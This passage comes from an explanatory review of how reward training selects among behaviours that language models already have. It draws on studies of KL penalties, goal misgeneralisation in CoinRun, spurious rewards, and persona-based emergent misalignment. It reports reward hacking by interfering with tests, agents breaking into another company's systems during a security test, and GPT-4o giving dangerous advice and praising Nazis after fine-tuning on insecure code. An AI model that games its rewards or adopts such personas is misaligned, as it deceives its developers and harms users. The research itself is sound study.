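Suppose the model starts with odds of 1:99 on component 1. If both components earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay 1:99. If component 1 earns 0.5 more and *β* = 0.1, the starting odds are multiplied by *e*⁵, or about 148, and become about 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. With the same difference in reward, doubling *β* to 0.2 lowers the probability to 11%, and halving *β* to 0.05 raises it to 99.6%.

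Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the general version of this formula as Bayes' rule. The best penalised model gives each output *x* the probability

π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where π₀(*x*) is its probability in the starting model and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting model acts as the prior, and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence. In the terms of the two explanations, the starting model supplies the bias, most of it acquired in pretraining, and reward does the selecting. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The penalised reward equals a constant minus *β* times the divergence of the model from π*, so it is highest when the two are identical.

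Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, any division of probability among them is equally good, so the optimum does not determine their odds. With the penalty, there is only one optimum, and it keeps the tied outputs in their original proportions.

The comparison with evidence has limits. Developers set the strength of reward by choosing *β*, whereas the strength of real evidence is fixed. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The formula also describes an optimum that training may not reach. As the hammer example shows, a component that earns more reward should gain probability at the optimum, but it can lose probability during training if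 the model hardly ever tries it.

Average reward is enough for the two-component formula only if training changes how often the model uses each component but not the components themselves. Otherwise, variation in reward also matters. Suppose component A always earns 0.5, while half of component B's outputs earn 1 and half earn 0. Their averages are equal, but with *β* = 0.1 the exponential averages about 148 for A and 11,014 for B, so the optimum multiplies B's odds by 74 by keeping B's successful outputs and dropping the others.

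The penalty also cannot preserve the odds between rules that produce identical outputs in training. It compares outputs, so it stays the same when those odds shift. The expected reward stays the same too, so neither prevents the odds from shifting for another reason, such as an update to weights that the two rules share with other tasks. The penalty holds tied rules at 1:99 only if their outputs differ in some way, for example in the model's written reasoning.

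The formula doesn't fit every training method. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that most methods include a penalty of this kind, but some have none. ProRL periodically replaces the starting model with a recent copy of the trained one. If training reached the optimum both before and after such a replacement, the component whose odds rose from 1:99 to 1.5:1 would end at about 222:1, while a component with no advantage would still be at 1:99.

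*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. A large enough advantage in reward also overwhelms any fixed penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves this for competing reasoning strategies. With two strategies, shifting the odds from 1:99 to 99:1 takes a reward difference, Δ*r*, of 9.2 times the penalty coefficient, *β*.

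A stronger penalty can preserve the starting mixture, but it can also limit learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried a *β* of 0.3 on a small model. On a planning task, the model kept a wide variety of solutions and found at least one correct answer in eight attempts 83% of the time. On a mathematics task, it found at least one only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that trained again on correct solutions found during training.

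### A toy model of reward-seeking

So far, each component has earned a fixed reward in a single kind of task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, lets components improve with practice and carry over between tasks. It examines when training produces a reward-seeker, meaning a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. The alternative is a set of local skills, each of which earns reward in one task without reasoning about it. If both work perfectly, they earn the same reward in training but may act differently elsewhere.

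On one task, let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward, *s* its expected reward when it does, and *l* its expected reward when it doesn't. The average reward is

*R* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*.

The difference *s* − *l* is the skill gap. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each depends on an adjustable number: *p* = σ(*z*), *s* = σ(*x*) and *l* = σ(*y*). Gradient ascent on *R* then gives

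d*z*/d*t* = *a*_z *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*),

d*x*/d*t* = *a*_x *p* *s*(1 − *s*),

d*y*/d*t* = *a*_y (1 − *p*) *l*(1 − *l*).

The first equation is the two-component equation with changing rewards. The other two describe how each skill improves with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants *a*_z, *a*_x and *a*_y are learnabilities, which measure how fast each quantity responds to training.

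On a single task, reward-seeking can win by starting with a lead in skill that the local skill does not close quickly, or by starting level and improving fast enough to get ahead. Neither is easy when reward-seeking is rare, because it then gets little practice.

Transfer can make up for this. If there are *N* similar tasks and progress on each one carries over to every other at a fraction *c* of its strength, the learnability *a* becomes *a*[1 + *c*(*N* − 1)]. Suppose the habit of reasoning about reward, and skill at it, transfer perfectly (*c* = 1), while local skills do not transfer (*c* = 0). Let all the learnabilities be 1, and the model start with *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.5. The table gives the initial rates of change.

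| Number of tasks | Habit (*z*) | Reward-seeking skill (*x*) | Local skill (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

With one task, the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill in less than two units of time, before the habit has grown much. The skill gap then becomes negative and the habit declines. With 200 tasks, the reward-seeking skill improves faster than the local one, so it stays ahead and the habit spreads.

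The post defines critical diversity as the number of tasks at which the outcome changes. In this example it is somewhat below 100, because the habit also grows while the skills compete. While *p* is small, *N* and *p* affect the habit and its skill almost entirely through their product, so a habit that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many tasks. Weaker transfer also raises the critical diversity. With *c* = 0.1, 991 tasks have the same effect as 100 tasks with perfect transfer. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, adding tasks would speed everything up equally and leave the winner unchanged.

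The post's author also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that varied in difficulty and in similarity to each other. The critical diversity again rose as the starting probability fell, and the relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes. The simulations assumed that reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The author also rescaled the distances between tasks to keep the numbers manageable, so only the line's slope is informative.

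This makes precise the selective account's prediction that extra tasks can favour a rule without testing it. But the prediction depends on a temporary difference in reward. Once both skills are near perfect, the skill gap is close to zero, and the model can end up with whichever component got ahead earlier.

The author regards the assumptions as unrealistic in several ways. The equations treat reward-seeking as a single quantity, sort every attempt into one of two types and simply add up transfer from different tasks. They also assume that when a model gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at the task when it does think about reward. Dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The author proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the skill gap, learnability and transfer, because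 existing training runs would be too hard to analyse.

One reader of the post wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skills, a network may do better to improve those skills directly. But if one general habit can replace many local skills, it may be easier to learn from any starting point. Another reader noted that arithmetic also transfers widely, so wide transfer doesn't show that a habit is reward-seeking. Motives tied to a particular kind of task might also bring the best strategies to mind more readily than thoughts about reward do. These objections concern the values of the skill gap and the learnabilities, which nobody has yet measured, and the equations alone aren't enough to predict whether reward-seeking will emerge.

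### From simple policies to complex ones

The equations so far omit how complicated each rule is for the network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, add this by extending the free-energy formula from loss to reward. A policy is a model's rule for choosing actions, and its regret *G* is the difference between the best achievable average reward and its own. For a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* episodes, the free energy near a policy is approximately

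*F* = *nG* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *λ* is the learning coefficient, as before. As with loss, a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one until *n* reaches a critical size *n**, given by

*n**/ln *n** = (difference in *λ*)/(difference in *G*).

Elliott and colleagues predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would also move from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones in sudden steps, and that *λ* would rise as regret fell.

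They tested this on a mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and anywhere in the grid with equal probability in the rest. The mouse earned more for arriving sooner. Training typically went through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if that was on the way.
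3. It went straight to the cheese.

Regret fell sharply between phases, and the estimate of *λ* rose. Across 25 networks with different seeds, the estimate averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. During the third phase, the estimate gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour stayed the same, which suggests that training was simplifying the representation of the same policy.

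Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it produced the most runs with two transitions. In some other settings, the networks skipped the second phase. The plateaus are also weak evidence for the theory, since the two-component equation produces them without any measure of complexity. In that equation, a better component that starts at 1% stays below 10% for most of its rise. The increase in *λ* is a more specific prediction, although a policy that uses the cheese's position would probably seem more complex by many measures.

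The theorem's main condition is that no episode can earn more than the optimal policy would from the same start. This holds when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent follows the Bayesian learner.

That gap matters most for coextensive rules. If the cheese were always in the corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" would earn the same reward, and under the free-energy formula the odds would shift further toward the rule with the lower *λ* with every episode. The learner's initial preferences add only a fixed amount to *F*, which the term *λ* ln *n* eventually outgrows. Under the penalised formula, the pull toward the starting model does not fade, so if the two rules produced distinguishable outputs, they would keep their starting odds however long training lasted. A preference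 acquired in pretraining could therefore survive long reward training with a penalty but lose to a simpler rule in training without one, provided that gradient descent behaves enough like the Bayesian learner.

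## Which rules reward-trained systems adopt

To find out what determines which rule a system adopts, researchers have trained systems on tasks where different rules earn the same reward, then tested them on cases where those rules lead to different behaviour.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it. The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

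When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Here the wrong goal was a proxy that had coincided with the intended goal in training.

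Counting the coins collected can miss this failure, because a player running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only be because the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that networks pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. If a player who ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of those levels, that player misses only 0.9% of the total reward (45% of 2%). A small but lasting difference in reward can therefore be enough to change which rule a network learns. The training levels don't have to cover every case either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), networks trained with coins anywhere in the last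 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout it.

The CoinRun networks had no pretraining and behaved consistently across random seeds, which is good evidence of innate bias. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn proxies that are simpler for them or give more frequent feedback, but did not measure how simple each rule was.

The researchers did show that the bias can differ between parts of one system. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. When they made the end wall passable, the actor walked through it each of the 114 times it got there, while the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value being at the wall, although both were trained on the same games.

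Networks learned different proxies in other games. Those that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Networks trained with the cheese placed at random in a small region around the corner also tended to go there, perhaps because heading for the corner usually brought them close to the cheese. In another maze, networks trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so they had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

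### Features that are easier to extract

A pretrained language model already represents many features of text when reward training begins. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the trained model relies on the features that are easiest to detect. They had GPT-2 continue film reviews, and rewarded positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and negative text if it did not. In one task the target was a high rating, and the word "review" was a spurious feature that accompanied it. A prompt might begin "9/10 review:" or "3/10:", so a model could earn full reward by using either the rating or the word.

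To measure how extractable a feature was, the researchers trained a classifier to detect it using the pretrained model. They calculated the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels and the classifier to someone who already has the inputs. A classifier that learns quickly needs few bits, so a shorter description means a more extractable feature. The word "review" took 117 bits and the rating took 207, so the word was easier to extract.

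When the training prompts never separated the two features, models tended to follow the more extractable one. The researchers then added prompts such as "2/10 review:", in which the spurious feature appeared without the target. The table shows what share of the training prompts had to be like this before the models earned a high reward on such prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Target (bits) | Spurious (bits) | Share needed |
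|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hyphen | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Initial "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| High rating | "Review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Initial hyphen | 907 | 171 | 50% |

With the amount of evidence in the last row, the reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time, which is right for 75% of the training prompts. The row therefore probably doesn't show that the model learned to count spaces.

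Even with the added prompts, no training prompt contained the target without the spurious feature, so "write positive text if the rating is high" and "write positive text if the rating is high and the word 'review' is present" earned the same reward. Training on more of the added prompts improved performance on prompts with only the target in the rating task, but not reliably in the others. The models had learned to stop relying on the spurious feature without necessarily learning to use the target alone.

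Cruz and colleagues measured extractability after pretraining, so their results suggest an acquired bias. But they compared different features in one pretrained model, and some of the differences in extractability may be innate. For example, checking whether a number is even may be hard for a transformer whatever text it was trained on. To separate acquired from innate bias, researchers would need to test the same features in models with different pretraining.

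### One style from several

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled the pretraining text by building their own models from scratch. The text was mathematical and included solved problems in up to three recognisable styles. Two of these, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, are Python code, and the third, OpenMathInstruct2, is ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to primary-school word problems.

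After reward training, models usually wrote in only one style. A model with 150 million weights, pretrained on all three styles, was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style before it finished its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period.

Reward training usually favoured the answer style that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and reward training made that style dominant. A second model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 text, started with a similar mixture, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate. This time, reward training made the OpenMathInstruct1 style dominant, and overall accuracy fell.

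The style a model ended up using also depended on its size. A model with a billion weights, pretrained on the same three styles as the smaller one, ended up writing prose, even though prose had been its rarest style and it had been more accurate in the TinyGSM style. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose.

These experiments show selection clearly because both the winning and losing styles are visible and come from known text. The models learned the available styles from that text, but innate differences also mattered, since models of different sizes learned different styles from the same text. The less accurate style sometimes won, which may be because a common style gets more practice and a larger model may improve faster at prose. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

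Choosing between styles accounts for only part of the improvement from reward training. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM, which has a single style, also became more accurate. The billion-weight model trained on all three styles improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on a harder set of problems not included in the reward training.

### Random rewards

Selection requires the reward to depend on what the model does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Even rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. The same spurious rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family,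 such as Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse.

Much of the improvement came from a habit Qwen already had. Before reward training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it had no means of running the code. The answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, that change would have added about 10 points, or half the improvement. Making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while doing the same with one Llama model lowered its score by 21.6 points.

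Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of this habit to clipping, a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so random rewards should push every behaviour up as often as down. But clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, clipping can stop the fall of a token that starts with a probability of 0.9 at 0.72, but it can never stop its rise, because the upper limit of 1.08 is out of reach. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach the limits in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does often. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased either the use of code or accuracy.

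On this account, the training algorithm had a built-in bias toward common behaviour, and pretraining had determined which behaviour was common. The random rewards did not select for any behaviour, because they did not depend on what the model did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, objected that Qwen's training data probably included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Neither model reproduced any of the problems published later. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement and rewarding wrong answers quickly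 made it worse.

This is strong evidence that the original gains overstated any improvement in reasoning. Shao's own results also support this. On a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the models' training data, training with rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that large gains from random rewards need not reflect improved ability.

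The cause of the gains from random rewards is still in dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's known training data, but this does not fully answer the objection that test problems leaked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third position, that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that a model benefits if it is already strong enough. It calls the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

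All three explanations involve something acquired in pretraining, whether a habit of writing code, memorised answers or mathematical skill. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that random rewards can make existing behaviour easier to use. When models were trained on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

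### Repeated attempts

If reward training only amplifies existing behaviour, the starting model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

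The table shows results, in per cent, for a Qwen model with seven billion weights on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reward training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Both can happen if training favours some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 51%.

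Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not. Lucky guesses don't explain the starting model's success. The researchers read its solutions to 25 primary-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

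Yue and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. Their results, including a comparison with distillation, fit the view that reward training selects from reasoning a model has already acquired. In distillation, a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model they tested solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts both were allowed. Distillation had added new reasoning, while reward training had mainly changed how often the model used the reasoning it already had.

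### Staying close to the starting model

Reward training reinforces only what the model produces, and this seems to keep the model near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from answers that someone else provides. They trained language models on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reward training preserved earlier abilities much better, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

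One experiment measured forgetting in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions earned full reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot. In the language models tested, it explained 71%.

A further experiment tested whether the difference arose because reward training also discourages wrong answers. Discouraging wrong answers had little effect. Models trained on their own answers stayed closer to the starting model than those trained on answers from elsewhere.

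Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the perfect solution that diverges least from the starting model. If the starting model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, the closest perfect model gives the two correct answers 60% and 40% of the time. Their ratio is unchanged, and the divergence from the starting model is ln 2, or about 0.69.

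The proof assumes that each training step keeps only the correct outputs and fits the model to them exactly, which ordinary gradient ascent does not do. In the earlier calculation with the same starting shares, the model eventually gave only the more common of the two answers. This gives a divergence of 1.20, still less than the 1.61 that would result from training the model to give only the rarer answer. The experimental result can therefore hold even where the theorem does not.

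This tendency to stay close is an innate bias of the training method, but what it preserves is learned. Like an explicit penalty, it can't favour one rule over another when both produce identical outputs in training, so something else has to determine which rule the system adopts, as happened in CoinRun.

### Abilities the starting model lacked

The evidence that reward training can create new abilities comes mainly from studies of longer training and of tasks with many steps. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the starting model. Wu and colleagues also report that correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on their new arithmetic problems above the starting model's estimated ceiling.

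*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this could happen. A model may be able to carry out each step of a problem but rarely complete all of them. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 95% per step would raise the overall rate to 36%. The starting model would almost never solve the problem, even in 256 attempts. Whether the trained model has a new ability or a stronger old one depends partly on how "new" is defined.

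*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence for both sides. It examined 29 problems on which a small Qwen model's most probable answer was wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The starting model solved each one within 64 attempts. In a separate experiment, most of the early improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. But after progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the format was marked leniently.

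*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in reward training but had one by the end. The paper interprets them as newly built, which would be construction rather than selection. However, a feature can be present without being active, so the measurements don't completely rule out that some of them existed earlier.

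In February 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* described the debate as unresolved, partly because leaked test problems make the results hard to interpret. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still called it open. It cited evidence that starting models can already check their work and backtrack, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

Most plausibly, short reward training mainly amplifies behaviour from pretraining, while longer training can also build on it. Most of the detailed measurements come from small models and fairly short training runs, so they probably understate how much new behaviour reward training can build. The more it builds, the less a model's initial mixture of behaviours will help predict the rule the model ends up following.

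## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

When developers train language models to write code, they often run tests on the code and reward code that passes. Sometimes a model can pass by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. The reward then strengthens whatever in the model produced the cheating, but developers can't tell from the reward what that was.

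The model could have learned a set of tricks, each of which works on a particular kind of test. It could instead have learned a drive for reward, the reward-seeking that *Physics of RL* modelled, or to act as a dishonest character for whom cheating is one kind of bad behaviour among many. If all three cheat equally well in training, they earn the same reward, and the rules they follow produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour in other situations.

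| Situation | Set of tricks | Drive for reward | Dishonest character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding test like those in training | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| An unfamiliar task with a score | Cheats if a known trick works | Looks for a new way to cheat | May cheat |
| A chance to deceive someone, with no score | Behaves as before | Behaves as before, unless it expects a reward | Deceives |

A model can also learn a mixture of these. During a security test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, which suggests a drive for reward.

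### The persona selection model

A model could acquire a dishonest character from its pretraining text, before anyone rewards it for cheating. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. In their account, a model learns to simulate many different people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting text well requires predicting what each would write next. Later training selects and refines one of these simulated characters, or personas, called the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

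To predict the effect of training a model to give the output *y* to the input *x*, one asks what sort of character would respond to *x* with *y*. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. A strict version of the idea, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, treats each training example as evidence in Bayes' rule. For a malicious character *M* and a helpful character *H*,

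new odds of *M* over *H* = old odds × *P*(*y* | *x*, *M*) / *P*(*y* | *x*, *H*).

Suppose the odds of *M* to *H* start at 1:999, and *M* is three times as likely as *H* to produce each example. Ten examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which makes *M* about 59 times as likely as *H*. The malicious character then also appears in conversations unrelated to the training examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and gave no warning of them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and praising Nazis. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions.

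By Bayes' rule, the flawed code makes a helpful character less probable, but it doesn't favour a generally malicious character over one who is helpful with everything except code, because both would have written it. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, argued that the selectively malicious character would be very strange and would hardly appear in pretraining text, so the generally malicious one is more probable from the start. On this account, a bias acquired in pretraining decides between the two. Evans did not regard this as a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviour.

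Models do learn something narrower when the data include good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The harmless recipes ruled out a character who is always malicious, but the model still extended the bad behaviour from fish recipes to other conversations about fish and the sea.

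### Personas inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the pretrained model's activity, so the features it found existed before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and measured which features became more active.

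Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers chose the 1,000 whose activity on a set of test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They artificially raised each one in the original GPT-4o and identified the ten that caused the most misbehaviour. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model give malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the others were related to sarcasm, so some of the bad advice may come from a satirical character rather than a malicious one.

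These experiments are good evidence of selection, because the features existed beforehand, grew during fine-tuning and changed the model's behaviour when the researchers altered them. Garson's test for selection also requires some components to lose out, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later reported some that did. In four open-weight models, fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of the features that caused misbehaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

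In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked even when the recordings came from the pretrained model. The correlation fits the selective account, but it doesn't show which part of the activity mattered.

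Reward can have the same effect as written examples. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, they suggest that the training drew on a representation of general misbehaviour already in the model. They also found that, under reward, a version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one, although the two kinds of model had responded similarly to written examples. Their explanation is that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs, which would be expected if reward strengthens only what the model already produces.

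Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a stable phenomenon. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal signature. If a few examples can displace a persona, it does not persist in the way needed to explain the effects of long training by selection. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data generalises so broadly.

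### Whether personas explain everything

Language models sometimes behave unlike any plausible character. Capable models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then answered that this was incorrect before reversing itself. Some nearly meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute such cases to poor simulation. They compare them to a story in which a character gives the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed attempt to simulate a person.

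Another finding is harder to explain by the Assistant alone. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability question, which is a kind of task the model prefers, and a harmful task. In 88% of the model's continuations the coin landed on the side for the preferred task, and in 1% it landed on the side for the harmful one. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Later training had therefore affected text that the model wrote in the user's voice rather than the Assistant's.

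Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from personas. The model could have goals of its own and only play the Assistant, or it could be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. Between these extremes, training could build a mechanism that switches personas for a purpose that none of the personas has. Suppose a model can simulate one person who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could simulate the first person lying or switch to the second. Switching would still mislead the user, although neither character would have lied.

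A drive for reward might also lie outside any persona. Evans told Qureshi that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour probably works through personas, but that reward hacking may reflect a motive not fully integrated into the Assistant persona.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most behaviour. One is that later training seems mainly to amplify what a model learned in pretraining. The other is that deep learning probably has an inductive bias toward reusing existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. Their theory combines inductive bias with selection. The bias toward reuse favours no particular character, so the pretraining text and the later training determine which one the model adopts. They expect that much longer training could build goal-directed behaviour outside personas, although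 they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when the amount of such training grew substantially.

### Demonstrations of cheating

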